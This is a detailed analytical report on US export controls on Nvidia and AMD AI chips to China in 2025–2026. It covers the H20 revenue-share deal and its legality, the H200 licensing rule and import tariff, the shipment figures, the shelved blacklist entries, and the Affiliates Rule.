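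Trump also called the H20 "obsolete" and said China already had the same thing under another name. That would be a reason to drop the control altogether. Krishnamoorthi argued that if the sales endangered national security, the government should prohibit them rather than make money from them.

A BIS official told Export Compliance Daily that some career employees there, including lawyers, learned of the deal from the news. Thea Kendler, who ran export licensing policy under Biden, said that as far as she knew, no administration had made such a deal before. Jeannette Chu, a former BIS adviser, could not see how the usual interagency review would apply.

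Fortune (2025) reported that Bessent soon presented the arrangement as a model for other companies that wanted to sell sensitive technology to China. Several former officials and industry lawyers wondered whether a company could strike a similar deal to supply a customer on the Entity List. No company is known to have tried, but being blacklisted would hurt a Chinese buyer much less if its supplier could pay for an exception.

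### Was the 15 percent legal?

Article I of the Constitution bans export taxes: "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." The government may charge exporters for a service, such as the use of a port, but the charge has to match the service. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), the Supreme Court struck down a harbor charge on exports because it was based on the value of the cargo, which is a poor measure of how much an exporter uses the harbor. A 15 percent share of revenue also rises with value, and it is hard to name a service Nvidia would get in return.

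Congress added a narrower ban in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), the law behind the licensing system. The government may not charge for the "submission, processing, or consideration" of a license application. Kendler reads this as ruling out any fee connected with a license. A defender of the deal could reply that Nvidia owes nothing when it applies or when BIS decides, only when it later makes a sale. That may satisfy the wording, but it does little for the apparent purpose of keeping officials from thinking about money while they judge an application.

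The best defense of the revenue share is probably that Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay it voluntarily, whereas a tax is compulsory. Peter Harrell, a National Security Council official under Biden, did not expect either company to sue over something it had agreed to, though he thought other exporters eventually would if such fees became routine.

Consent probably does not also settle the constitutional question. Nvidia could not sell the chip without a license, and Trump said openly that payment was his condition. If agreement on those terms were enough, the government could get around the ban on export taxes by prohibiting any export and then selling an exemption. Geoffrey Gertz of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, saw "a very good chance" that the courts would strike the arrangement down.

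Calling the payment voluntary also means that Nvidia may decline to make it. The BIS official said the licenses did not make the deal a condition. "If nothing shows up, I've got licenses," Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told Bloomberg at the end of August, as quoted in TechRepublic's *Nvidia Awaits Rules on US Plan to Take 15% of China Sales*. She would not pay until she saw a proper regulation. The government could write the 15 percent into a rule or a license and invite a lawsuit under the Constitution and ECRA, or leave it unwritten and have no way to collect it.

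### What the government collected on the H20

In an August 2025 filing quoted by Capital Brief, Nvidia said US officials had expressed an "expectation" that the government would receive 15 percent of revenue from licensed H20 sales. The company said it had not yet shipped any H20s under the new licenses and that the government had published no regulation requiring the payment. It also warned investors that a request for a share of revenue could expose it to litigation and help competitors who did not have to pay.

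There was still no regulation by May 2026. Nvidia's *Quarterly Report on Form 10-Q* for the three months to April 26 now put the expected share at "15% or more", but mentioned no payment in its account of the H20 licenses.

The 15 percent share applied to very little revenue. In August 2025 Nvidia thought it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion worth of H20s in a single quarter if the political problems eased, according to investingLive's *Nvidia (NVDA) call now*. It sold about $50 million worth. On Nvidia's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), Kress said large orders "never materialized" because of geopolitics and growing competition in China. Sales under the August licenses totaled only about $60 million, or roughly 5,000 chips at the $12,000 per chip that IFP assumed, compared with the 1.3 million chips that Chinese companies had tried to order in early 2025.

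Nvidia's May filing partly attributes the lack of orders to Chinese government statements that discouraged customers. After American lawmakers proposed requiring certain built-in features in AI chips, the Chinese government publicly questioned whether the H20 had hidden vulnerabilities. Nvidia denied that it had any. The bills had not become law, so the prospect of on-chip safeguards was enough to put sales at risk.

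### The H200 decision

In early December 2025, about six weeks after he met Xi in South Korea, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers and that the US government would take 25 percent of the revenue. This was a much larger concession than allowing H20 sales. The H200 matches the H100 in computing power, has six to seven times the H20's processing performance, and is good at training as well as inference.

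Trump said the sales would keep American companies ahead by reducing demand for Chinese chips, according to *Lawmakers Press US on Nvidia H200 China Licenses* (2025), a Reuters story on Newsmax. Officials had reportedly come to see Huawei's progress as a reason to allow some sales while holding back Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*.

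The Straits Times' *US lawmaker demands details on Trump’s decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips* reports that Moolenaar disputed the evidence in a letter to Lutnick. He wrote that Huawei's gains rested on a chip it had obtained illegally through shell companies from suppliers in Taiwan and South Korea. He expected Huawei's next chip to be worse, because Chinese factories would have to make it on their own. If he was right, Trump loosened the controls just as they were about to show results.

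Senator Warren and Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, objected on legal grounds. ECRA commits the United States to restricting exports that would contribute significantly to another country's military potential. Meeks noted in a letter, covered in Fox News' *Democrats warn Trump green-lighting Nvidia AI chip sales could boost China's military*, that the Justice Department had recently called chips like the H200 "integral to modern military applications". That description is awkward for the administration when another department is preparing to license the chip, but ECRA's policy statement gives the administration considerable discretion, and a court would probably be reluctant to overrule it on a question of military significance.

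Fear of Chinese retaliation does not explain this decision very well. The two presidents had just agreed on a truce, and no public Chinese threat was tied to the H200. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, which draws on Reuters, refers to a licensing agreement negotiated by Washington and Beijing, but Warren and Meeks had to ask whether any written agreement existed. Tom's Hardware, citing The Information, reports that after Trump's announcement Chinese regulators called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent to ask how many H200s they would want, and considered limiting imports to companies that also bought Chinese chips. A government that had bargained hard for the H200 would presumably have already known how many its companies wanted.

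Lobbying is a better explanation. Republic World says the decision followed months of effort by Huang. Revenue is also a more plausible explanation than it was for the H20, since this time Trump named the government's share when he announced the sales. But The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that Nvidia also pushed for permission to sell Blackwell chips in China, and Trump never gave it.

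### The rule of January 2026

BIS carried out the decision through its rule of January 15, 2026, which allows case-by-case review of chips up to the H200's level only if the seller meets a list of conditions. A summary by the law firm Baker McKenzie sets them out:

- **American supply.** The seller must certify that the exports will not delay any order from a US customer for its advanced chips, and will not take up factory capacity that would otherwise produce equally or more advanced chips for US users.
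- **Volume cap.** Total processing performance shipped to China and Macau may not exceed 50 percent of what the seller has shipped of the same product to customers in the United States.
- **Testing.** Before export, an independent laboratory with its headquarters in the United States must confirm what the chips can do. It may test a sample from each batch.
- **Customer checks.** The buyer must screen its own customers and keep out military users, companies on the Entity List and other prohibited parties, including those who would only use the chips remotely. The seller must describe the physical security at the buyer's site and list remote users with ties to China, Russia and several other countries.
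- **Cloud providers.** If the buyer rents out computing power, it may not pass on the weights (the learned parameters) of models trained on the chips to anyone whom the license does not name, unless BIS agrees.

The cap compares shipments of the same product, so it allows one chip for China for every two shipped in the United States. It rises as American customers buy more, with no fixed ceiling.

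Testing catches a seller who ships a better chip than the license allows, but it doesn't show where the chip goes afterwards. The rule relies instead on promises about how a Chinese data center will screen its users and guard its machines, and BIS would need another way to find out if a promise was broken.

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the rule in January by saying that sales under controlled conditions would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem", as quoted in Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*.

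### A tariff instead of a fee

Trump imposed the 25 percent payment as a tariff on imports, in a proclamation signed as the BIS rule came out. The rule's conditions do not include the payment.

The United States can collect 25 percent as an import tariff on H200s bound for China because the BIS rule effectively requires them to pass through US territory first. TSMC makes the chip in Taiwan, and Nvidia could otherwise ship it directly to China. But case-by-case review is available only for exports from the United States, and shipments from any other country still face a presumption of denial. The licenses also require an inspection in the United States. The chips therefore go from Taiwan to the United States, where the importer pays the tariff and a laboratory tests them, and then back across the Pacific to China.

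None of the lawyers and officials quoted above assessed this route, but it seems considerably safer than the 15 percent deal. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports but allows taxes on imports. Congress has also given the President power to impose some tariffs himself, and Trump relied on Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which covers imports that threaten national security. ECRA's ban on fees is less of a problem, since customs officers collect the money on the goods and BIS charges nothing for the application. A published tariff also applies to every importer of the listed chips, whereas the 15 percent came out of a conversation between the President and one chief executive. The proclamation gives Nvidia what Kress, in August 2025, called "a true regulatory document", so the company has no need to wait for one.

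The tariff could still be challenged in court. Baker McKenzie notes that it exempts chips imported to support the American technology supply chain and domestic manufacturing. It therefore falls mainly on chips imported for re-export, and a challenger could argue that it is an export tax collected at import. A judge might also ask how a chip that spends a few days in an American laboratory on its way to China threatens national security. Nvidia's May 2026 filing still lists litigation among the possible consequences of the tariff, along with customers refusing to bear the cost. But someone with standing would have to sue, and the companies that pay the tariff have a reason not to, because they want the export licenses.

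### What China bought

In December 2025, Nvidia told Chinese clients that it aimed to ship between 40,000 and 80,000 H200s from stock before the Lunar New Year in mid-February, according to Reuters reporting carried by Newsmax. The US government did not begin granting licenses until February, for what Nvidia called "small amounts". In the three months to April 26, 2026, Nvidia shipped no H20s, H200s or other Hopper data center chips to China.

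Licensing was the bottleneck only briefly. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the Commerce Department approved exports of 879,000 Nvidia H200 and AMD MI325X chips, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that companies had asked to ship. The House Foreign Affairs Committee published these figures on November 19, 2026, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The volume cap would allow all 879,000 to ship only if American customers had bought at least 1.76 million of the same chips.

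The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD AI chip shipments*, which cites Reuters. All four companies, which together account for 31 percent of the total, are on a Pentagon list of companies with alleged ties to the Chinese military. McGuire, a former US official, called that share "astonishing" and doubted that Commerce had done a serious security review, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. The Pentagon list does not by itself block exports, so the approvals did not necessarily break the January rule, but they suggest that officials read its ban on military users narrowly.

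By May, about ten Chinese companies had permission to buy the H200 but none had received any, according to Outlook India, citing Reuters. In July, Kessler told the House committee that shipments had started but were very few. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) described deliveries as negligible even though more buyers had licenses.

The first chips for ByteDance and Tencent arrived in August, when Beijing began to approve imports case by case. According to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), American licenses allowed each company up to about 100,000 chips, but most of the chips had to stay outside mainland China. In its August forecast for the next quarter, Nvidia still excluded Chinese sales of data center processors.

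Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026. It did not disclose how much of this came from the H200, and Financial Express warns against treating the whole figure as H200 revenue. Reuters reported in November that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing would not let them into the mainland in large numbers, and that several big internet companies had each received about 10,000.

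The $2.4 billion cannot include most of the chips in Hong Kong. Spread over 600,000 chips, it would come to $4,000 each, a third of the price of the much weaker H20. Either Nvidia had not yet booked them as sales, or the number is wrong.

On November 17 Kress, acting chief executive since Huang's resignation, told analysts that Nvidia was "no longer shipping" licensed Hopper chips to China and had left them out of its forecast. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. An analyst quoted in CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* thought Nvidia wanted to reassure regulators after the scandal around Huang. If the reports of stock in Hong Kong are right, that stock would have been a commercial reason to stop. The US government had not withdrawn its permission, and the Commerce Department was still defending the January rule two days later,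 when the House committee published its figures.

Huang's reinstatement on November 23 does not seem to have restarted the sales. The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back* predicted that his return would bring Chinese AI companies little relief, and quoted a consultant who expected Nvidia to "double down on compliance". Within days the company went further, telling customers in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia that it would not deliver advanced chips there, according to a Financial Times report relayed by the Hungarian news site Infostart in *Jensen Huang bőrdzsekije újra fénylik, de az Nvidia mozgástere egyre szűkül* (2026). It was unclear whether the halt was temporary.

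### Does the money give Washington a reason not to punish?

When Trump announced the 15 percent deal, Harrell warned of "perverse budgetary incentives" for agencies to raise money by issuing licenses that harm national security. Moolenaar had a similar worry about the precedent. The same incentive would discourage officials from revoking a license, because cutting off a Chinese buyer that broke the terms of sale would also cut off a source of federal revenue.

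The strength of the incentive depends on how much money is involved. All the amounts in the right-hand column below are calculated, and no public record confirms that the government received any of them. For the chips that Commerce approved or companies requested, the table assumes the H20's price of $12,000, which is certainly too low for an H200.

| Sales to China | Value | Rate | Government's share |
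|---|---|---|---|
| H20, August to October 2025 | $50 million | 15% | $7.5 million |
| H20 in one quarter, as Nvidia had hoped | $2–5 billion | 15% | $300–750 million |
| Licensed Hopper chips, quarter to October 25, 2026 | $2.4 billion | 25% | $600 million |
| All 879,000 chips approved by May 2026 | $10.5 billion | 25% | $2.6 billion |
| All 3.4 million chips requested | $40.8 billion | 25% | $10.2 billion |

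The $600 million for the best quarter is a rough estimate. The tariff applies to a chip's declared value when it enters the United States, which may be lower than the price the Chinese customer pays, and any H20s in the total would not have owed the tariff on the same terms. But if the chips stuck in Hong Kong came through the United States, as their licenses require, the importer has already paid the tariff on them, even if Beijing never lets them in.

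The federal government takes in more than $5 trillion a year. Four quarters like the one ending in October 2026 would have added $2.4 billion, or about 0.05 percent. Even selling every chip that companies asked to ship would have brought in about 0.2 percent of one year's revenue at the assumed price. A treasury secretary would have little reason to overlook a serious security breach to protect sums that small, and the BIS officials who review licenses have even less, because the tariff goes to the Treasury and not into their budget. Nvidia had little at stake either. The $2.4 billion was about 2 percent of its revenue for the quarter, which may be why it could give up the business without much visible harm.

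Trump's political stake could matter more than the money. He presented the revenue share as a deal he had personally negotiated, so revoking licenses soon afterwards would amount to admitting that the deal was a mistake. Officials below him would know that and might be reluctant to act, regardless of how much the Treasury earns. This reluctance would be hard to detect from outside.

The remote-access rule of November 2026 is a poor test of whether the administration will restrict sales at its own expense, because chips that go straight from Asian factories to data centers in Southeast Asia never enter the United States and incur no tariff. A better test would be the revocation of an H200 license held by a large Chinese buyer, but no such case has come to light. At the H20's price, a buyer using an allowance of 100,000 chips would generate about $300 million in tariffs, perhaps double that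 at a realistic price for the H200. The importer pays the tariff before the chips reach China, so if the government revoked the license after catching the buyer breaking the rules, it would already have the money for every chip delivered and would lose only what it might have collected on the rest.

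## New rules and blacklist entries held back before talks and summits

The administration could delay a new restriction without telling anyone, whereas it had to announce and defend its decision to let Nvidia sell the H20 again. From May 2025 onward, newspapers reported that officials had drafted or approved a series of measures against China but had not published them, often when talks or a summit were approaching.

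A delay of this kind is harder to prove than a reversal. The H20 reversal can be dated at both ends, from Nvidia's April filing and its July announcement. Draft rules and votes on blacklist entries stay inside the government, and a department can always say it is still working on them. Nearly all the information comes from anonymous officials, who probably wanted the stalled measure to go ahead and may exaggerate how close it was. The sources in different articles can't be added up, because the same few people may have spoken to several reporters. The most convincing reports name a formal step the measure had already passed.

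### Delays during the talks of 2025

Three days after the Geneva statement of May 12, the Financial Times, citing five people, reported that the Commerce Department had compiled a list of Chinese chipmakers to blacklist. The list included ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's top maker of memory chips, and subsidiaries of Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC) and Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), which were already on the Entity List themselves. Some officials argued that blacklisting the companies then could hurt the trade talks, according to Klimasinska's *Trump Admin Split on Adding Chinese Chipmakers to Blacklist* (2025), a Bloomberg summary of the story. The White House and the Commerce Department declined to comment, according to IDNFinancials' *US threatens to blacklist Chinese chip giants*.

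BIS did not add CXMT to its blacklist. Later that month, though, the government restricted chip-design software and jet engine parts, so officials were still willing to take some provocative steps. They may have been saving new blacklist entries for later.

Outside observers disagreed in the same way about a proposal to extend the existing limits on equipment for advanced chips to equipment for making everyday semiconductors. In June, the research firm Trivium China (2025) expected Washington to "dust off these plans" if tensions flared up again. At the end of July, a researcher interviewed by Export Compliance Daily (2025) thought officials were holding back "because of the fear that this will reignite a trade war" in which the US might be in a weaker position than they had assumed. Neither was reporting what officials had said in private.

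The Financial Times made the broadest claim on July 28, the day American and Chinese officials met in Stockholm. It reported that BIS had been told in recent months to avoid tough moves on China, partly to help Trump secure a meeting with Xi. Engadget's *Trump temporarily drops export controls to smooth negotiations with China* says the newspaper relied on eight people, including current and former officials. Trump reportedly wanted to avoid angering Xi because China might further restrict rare earths and magnets. Reuters could not immediately verify the story and got no reply from the White House or the Commerce Department outside business hours, according to its *Trump pauses export controls to bolster China trade deal, FT says*. The White House and BIS did not answer the trade press either, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Ordered to Halt Tough China Controls Amid Trade Talks,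 Report Says*. Eight is a good number of sources, but "avoid tough moves" does not identify a measure, so outsiders cannot check whether a particular rule was ready to publish.

Four days later, *US Commerce Disorganization Stalls Thousands of Export Approvals* (2025), a Reuters report carried by Marine Link, gave a rather different account of the same bureau. Two sources said turmoil had left BIS nearly paralyzed. Thousands of license applications were stuck, and one trade consultant described delays for sensors and radars bound for Latin America. BIS had also not published rules that staff had drafted months earlier, including one to extend the blacklist to subsidiaries. The missing rules could therefore reflect either an order from above or an office that had stopped working properly.

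Officials may have left one of the missing rules unwritten because they did not want it, rather than because of a foreign threat. BIS had promised in May to replace the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, but by late July two industry sources said officials might not replace it after all, according to Semafor's *Trump may not replace Biden-era AI rule* (2025). A year later, Kessler told Congress that he did not think the rule was "worth replacing", as quoted in AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*.

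Any instruction BIS received that summer did not last. In September the bureau added 32 organizations to the Entity List, 23 of them in China, its first additions since March, according to Thomson Reuters' *U.S. expands entity list to counter military support and trade diversion* (2025). The research firm Kharon noted that this came two days after Trump withdrew the nomination of Landon Heid, a China hawk, for the post that oversees the list. At the end of the month BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, and on October 8 it added another 29 entries, 19 of them in China, according to the legal blog International Trade Insights. All three steps came before Trump and Xi's October 30 meeting, so a strict policy of not provoking Beijing before a summit would have ruled them out.

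### Measures shelved after the truce

China responded in October with its rare earth controls, and the two presidents then agreed on the truce. From November, delays were also reported outside BIS. Borter's *Trump's Semiconductor Tariff Plan Likely Delayed, Reuters Says* (2025) summarizes a Reuters story in which unnamed sources said Trump's planned tariffs on imported semiconductors were likely to be late because officials wanted to avoid friction with China. In January 2026, Trump did impose a narrow chip tariff that applies to H200s bound for China.

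In early December the Financial Times reported that the administration had halted plans to sanction China's Ministry of State Security, the country's main civilian intelligence agency. The sanctions were meant to punish Salt Typhoon, a years-long hacking campaign against telephone companies in the United States and elsewhere. The Standard's *US halted plans to sanction Chinese spy agency to maintain trade truce* says the newspaper also reported, citing several US officials, that the administration would not enact major new export controls against China.

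The Treasury declined to comment. A US official told Axios that the administration sought good trade relations "without compromising on our national and economic security", and pointed out that it still banned exports of Nvidia's top-of-the-line Blackwell chips. Axios' *How China is shackling Trump's cyber agenda* (2025) adds that, a week after the report, the administration had still not publicly responded to the hacking.

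A longer list followed in February 2026. The administration had shelved several technology measures ahead of Trump's trip to Beijing, four people told Reuters, whose report The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, carried. The measures were:

- a ban on China Telecom's operations in the United States, and one on the US internet business of China Unicom and China Mobile;
- restrictions on selling Chinese equipment to American data centers;
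- a ban on domestic sales of routers made by TP-Link, a California company spun off from a Chinese one;
- a measure to keep Chinese electric trucks and buses off the American market.

Two of the people said that Kessler had stalled these measures for much of 2025, saying he needed the agreement of the White House and Lutnick. After the October truce, two said, managers told the staff responsible to "focus on Iran and Russia". In January the Commerce Department removed the head of that office. The department said it was actively using its powers against foreign technology threats, but did not comment on the change of focus. Neither Kessler nor the White House responded. Semafor's *Trump administration holds off on China tech curbs* (2026) reports that Democratic lawmakers that same week accused the White House of sidelining officials who worked on China's technology threat.

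Wendy Cutler, a former American trade negotiator, told Reuters she was not surprised. She said China had made clear that stable relations meant no more export controls or similar measures, and that its power over rare earths "ties the president's hands". If she is right, officials were responding to Beijing's stated general condition rather than to a specific penalty for measures on routers or buses.

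At least one of the measures may have changed for an unrelated reason. Two sources said TP-Link had approached the Commerce Department in 2025 with ways to meet the department's concerns, which could have led to a milder rule even without a summit. The company denies that it is under foreign control or poses a security risk.

### Approved for the blacklist but not published

The strongest report, Reuters' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms*, came on June 16, 2026. Two people told Reuters that the interagency committee that decides on blacklist entries had approved adding DeepSeek, CXMT and other companies in 2025, but that Commerce had not published the entries. According to the article, the United States had held off listing more than 100 companies besides those two. Unlike earlier accounts, this one specifies a formal vote. It also fits the committee's voting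 rules, which make a deadlock unlikely.

The evidence varies by group of companies. One source said that at least 75 Chinese organizations working on advanced chips, chipmaking equipment or AI models had gone through the committee. One of the original two sources said that others were due for listing because they had supplied Russian drones later recovered in Poland. A third source said that officials had identified dozens of Chinese companies in 2025 for selling restricted Nvidia chips to Chinese universities. These sellers are the nearest equivalent to a buyer who breaks the terms of a license, but the claim comes from only one source, who is not reported as saying that the committee had voted on them.

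One of the two main sources and several other people said that since late 2025 Kessler had tried to avoid listing Chinese parties for fear of escalating tensions with Beijing. BIS did not directly tell Reuters why it had published nothing, saying only that it used many tools, including the Entity List, "on a daily basis". When Representative Meeks raised the matter at the July 14 hearing, Kessler answered that it was important to enforce the existing list, AsiaOne reports.

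Trump authorized a crackdown on companies suspected of diverting Nvidia chips three times in 2026, but Commerce Secretary Lutnick repeatedly stalled it, according to an Axios story of November 11 retold in Reuters' *Lutnick stalled Trump crackdown on diversion of Nvidia chips to China*. The White House and Lutnick's spokesperson did not immediately comment. The Commerce Department denied a report that Bessent had confronted Lutnick over the issue, according to IBTimes UK's *'Not to Stab Each Other'* (2026). If Axios was right, Lutnick may have thought he was protecting Trump's diplomacy.

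Asked about the June report, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman repeated that Washington should stop using trade and technology as weapons. But experts quoted in the state-run Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026) saw "a positive signal" for the relationship.

### Which measures concerned chips?

Several of the shelved measures would have protected American networks and markets from Chinese products. Shelving them is some evidence of how much the administration wanted to avoid a quarrel, but weaker evidence of whether it would cut off a Chinese company that misused American chips. The table lists the main reports.

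| First reported | Measure | Subject | People cited | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Blacklisting CXMT and subsidiaries of SMIC and YMTC | Chipmaking | Five | CXMT still off the list on November 23, 2026 |
| July 2025 | General instruction to BIS to avoid tough moves | All controlled exports | Eight | BIS listed 23 organizations in China in September |
| December 2025 | Sanctions on the Ministry of State Security | Hacking | Several | No public response a week later |
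| February 2026 | Bans on Chinese telecoms, routers, data center equipment, trucks and buses | Chinese products and services in the United States | Four | On hold in February 2026 |
| June 2026 | Blacklisting DeepSeek, CXMT and more than 100 others | Mostly chips and AI, also drones | Two, and a third on some groups | DeepSeek and CXMT still off the list on November 23, 2026 |

A shortage of staff at BIS cannot explain why the Treasury held back sanctions on a spy agency. Something must have been affecting more than one department by December 2025, and the truce is the most likely cause.

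But the government still took some unfriendly steps. On June 8, 2026, the Pentagon added more than 60 names to its list of Chinese military companies, which now included CXMT, SMIC and YMTC, according to TechInsights' *Compliance Monitor Commentary* (2026). That list governs purchases by defense contractors, not exports. The Pentagon was therefore publicly describing CXMT as a military company while another department kept it off the Entity List.

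### Thirteen months without an addition

The Entity List provides a check that does not depend on anonymous sources, because BIS publishes every addition. It published none between October 8, 2025, and November 23, 2026, a gap of 411 days. The average interval from 2018 to 2024 was 35 days, according to Koren and Spicher (2026), in *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008*, an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies. At that pace, BIS would have issued eleven rounds of additions during the gap. When Koren and Spicher wrote in June, the gap was already the longest since 2008, and it lasted another five months.

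Blacklist additions had been falling before they stopped. BIS added 463 entries in 2022 and 465 in 2023, according to a 2026 letter to Lutnick and Kessler from Senator Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee. More than 240 of the companies added in 2024 were Chinese, according to the monitoring group Global Trade Alert. Miller & Chevalier count 82 additions in March 2025, 32 in September and 29 in October, a total of 143 under the Trump administration that year.

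The gap ended when BIS listed Megaspeed, a suspected diverter of Nvidia chips, and six other companies linked to it. All seven are in Singapore, Malaysia or Thailand, according to The Business Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed chip firm linked to Nvidia scandal*, so the gap continued for companies located in China.

Matt Pearl, a technology specialist at the same center as Koren and Spicher, told Axios that past administrations had also commonly toned down actions against China during economic negotiations. Law firm partners and associates who deal with BIS see more of a break with the past. Timura and Toussaint (2026), in *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up*, call the use of export controls as a diplomatic bargaining chip a departure from past practice. The two views are compatible, but Pearl's point can explain only so much. The 35-day average covers Trump's first trade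 war and several Biden summits with Xi, so any earlier pauses must have been short.

The events of November 2026 also don't fit a simple rule that the US holds back new controls before summits. BIS released its remote-access rule two days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and blacklisted Megaspeed four days after they parted, with another meeting expected in December. By then, the scandal around Nvidia's chief executive had made inaction politically damaging in the US.

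### Could staff losses explain the gap?

BIS was struggling with staff losses. Its headcount had fallen by 101 people, or 19 percent, since 2024, according to *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, an April 2026 Bloomberg investigation in Transport Topics. Ten of the twelve most senior posts in the unit that writes rules and reviews licenses had changed hands. The office that handles restrictions on foreign technology in the United States had lost about half of a group of roughly 85 people. That loss alone could have slowed the measures on routers and data center equipment.

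Licensing also slowed. The average application took 62 days in 2025, up from 38 in 2023, according to Warren's letter. An industry association found that licenses for chip exports to allies such as Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom took 76 days in the first half of 2025. Fear of Beijing's reaction is unlikely to explain delays for allies. Several people told Bloomberg that Kessler insisted on being able to veto nearly every license, and that Lutnick often demanded the final say. A person familiar with BIS operations called the account of Lutnick's role false and denied that tighter control had caused a backlog. The person attributed the drop in licenses processed partly to a 43-day government shutdown and a 15 percent fall in applications.

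Still, these troubles do not explain well why entries that the committee had already approved were held back. Publishing an entry after the vote takes little work, and BIS did similar work in difficult conditions. In March 2025, when Export Compliance Daily (2025) was already reporting departures and a shortage of licensing officers, the bureau listed 80 organizations at once. Kessler then called the Entity List "one of many powerful tools at our disposal", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *US expands China trade blacklist, closes subsidiary loopholes*. BIS published its October additions during the shutdown, which ran from October 1 to November 12. The process for changing the list was still working in November, at least for a change that Beijing would welcome. On November 10, BIS removed one company in China and six aliases of another after a committee review, according to KPMG's *U.S. BIS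 removes entity, aliases from Entity List* (2025).

BIS also kept punishing sellers. It fined Applied Materials, an American maker of chip equipment, about $252 million in February 2026, and the German company Bosch about $36 million in June, Miller & Chevalier report. Six of the seven enforcement actions in the first half of the year concerned violations of the Entity List, according to Koren and Spicher. These cases show that the administration was willing to enforce the list against Western companies while it added no Chinese ones. They do not prove that the people who prepare listings had time to spare, because enforcement has its own staff and received most of the bureau's new money.

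The best evidence for a cause other than China is that BIS stopped blacklisting companies in all countries, not just China. Nine of the 29 entries in October 2025 were in Turkey and one was in the United Arab Emirates. After that, BIS added no companies in Turkey, the Emirates or Iran, although managers had reportedly told one of its offices to concentrate on Iran and Russia. Caution about Beijing could explain part of this if the networks that supply Iran and Russia run through Chinese companies, but probably not all of it.

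Judging by the numbers, the gap also appears to have more than one cause. BIS would have added about 520 entries during the gap at its 2023 rate, or about 225 at the slower rate the administration kept from its inauguration to October 2025. The backlog of just over 100 companies that Reuters described is between a fifth and a half of those totals. Nobody may have proposed the remaining companies, either because the experts had left or because those who remained saw no point in preparing entries that would not be published. Warren asked Lutnick and Kessler in July whether the committee was still meeting regularly to consider additions. The committee's minutes would show how many names reached a vote after October 2025 and what happened to them.

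## The Affiliates Rule: issued in September 2025, suspended in November

The Affiliates Rule is on the public record, unlike most of the measures that officials reportedly held back. BIS issued it on September 29, 2025, and ten days later China announced sweeping controls on rare earths. BIS suspended the rule on November 10 as part of a deal between the two presidents.

### The loophole and the 50 percent test

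Before the rule, restrictions on a blacklisted company also covered any branch in the same country that was not "legally distinct" from it, but a subsidiary with its own legal identity could keep buying American goods until the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) listed it by name. In the text of the rule, *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), BIS officials complained that listed companies could set up new firms to deceive exporters, and that BIS then had to publish further rules to cover them.

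In September 2025, for example, BIS listed Shanghai Suochen, a Chinese maker of engineering software, and one of its direct subsidiaries for supplying China's military industry. Kharon found that several companies a level further down the ownership chain had dealt with the Chinese military for years but were not on the list.

Under the new rule, the restrictions apply automatically to any foreign company in which listed companies hold 50 percent or more. The Treasury has long used the same threshold for its own sanctions. In the simplest case, a listed parent owns 60 percent of a subsidiary, and the subsidiary needs no entry of its own. BIS also gives a harder example:

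- Companies A and B are both on the Entity List. A owns 35 percent of company C and B owns 15 percent. Together they hold 50 percent, so the restrictions apply to C.
- C owns 50 percent of company D. Because the restrictions apply to C, they apply to D as well.

The listed companies' combined financial interest in D is only 25 percent, but the test does not multiply stakes down the chain. If A and B face different restrictions, the stricter set applies to C, even if the owner subject to it holds the smaller stake.

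A listed owner could still avoid the rule by cutting its stake to 49 percent. BIS partly anticipated this and told exporters to treat a significant minority stake as a warning sign, and to apply for a license if they could not work out who owned a customer. BIS can also list a company by name even if it falls below the ownership threshold.

The rule affected advanced AI chips less than ordinary components, tools and software, because exporters already needed a license to ship those chips to any company headquartered in China. It also made the blacklist a heavier punishment, since a company could no longer get around its listing by founding a new subsidiary.

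WireScreen (2025), a company that sells data on Chinese businesses, counted more than 20,000 Chinese entities affected by the rule, compared with about 1,300 China-related names already on the list. But its count includes entities that have closed or lost their registration. Kharon, which also sells screening data, and the Chinese government both referred to thousands of newly covered subsidiaries. Huawei alone had 131 majority-owned subsidiaries outside the restrictions in the summer of 2025, according to WireScreen data in The Wire China.

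BIS expected only about 170 more license applications a year from the Entity List part of the rule, and later estimated 245 for the whole rule. Most of the affected companies presumably bought nothing that needed a license, and some American suppliers would have stopped selling to them instead of applying. The larger numbers therefore count the companies the rule covered and don't measure how much trade it would have stopped.

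### A draft that may date from May

The rule came "after some months of speculation", according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. It was one of the unpublished drafts that Reuters had reported on in August.

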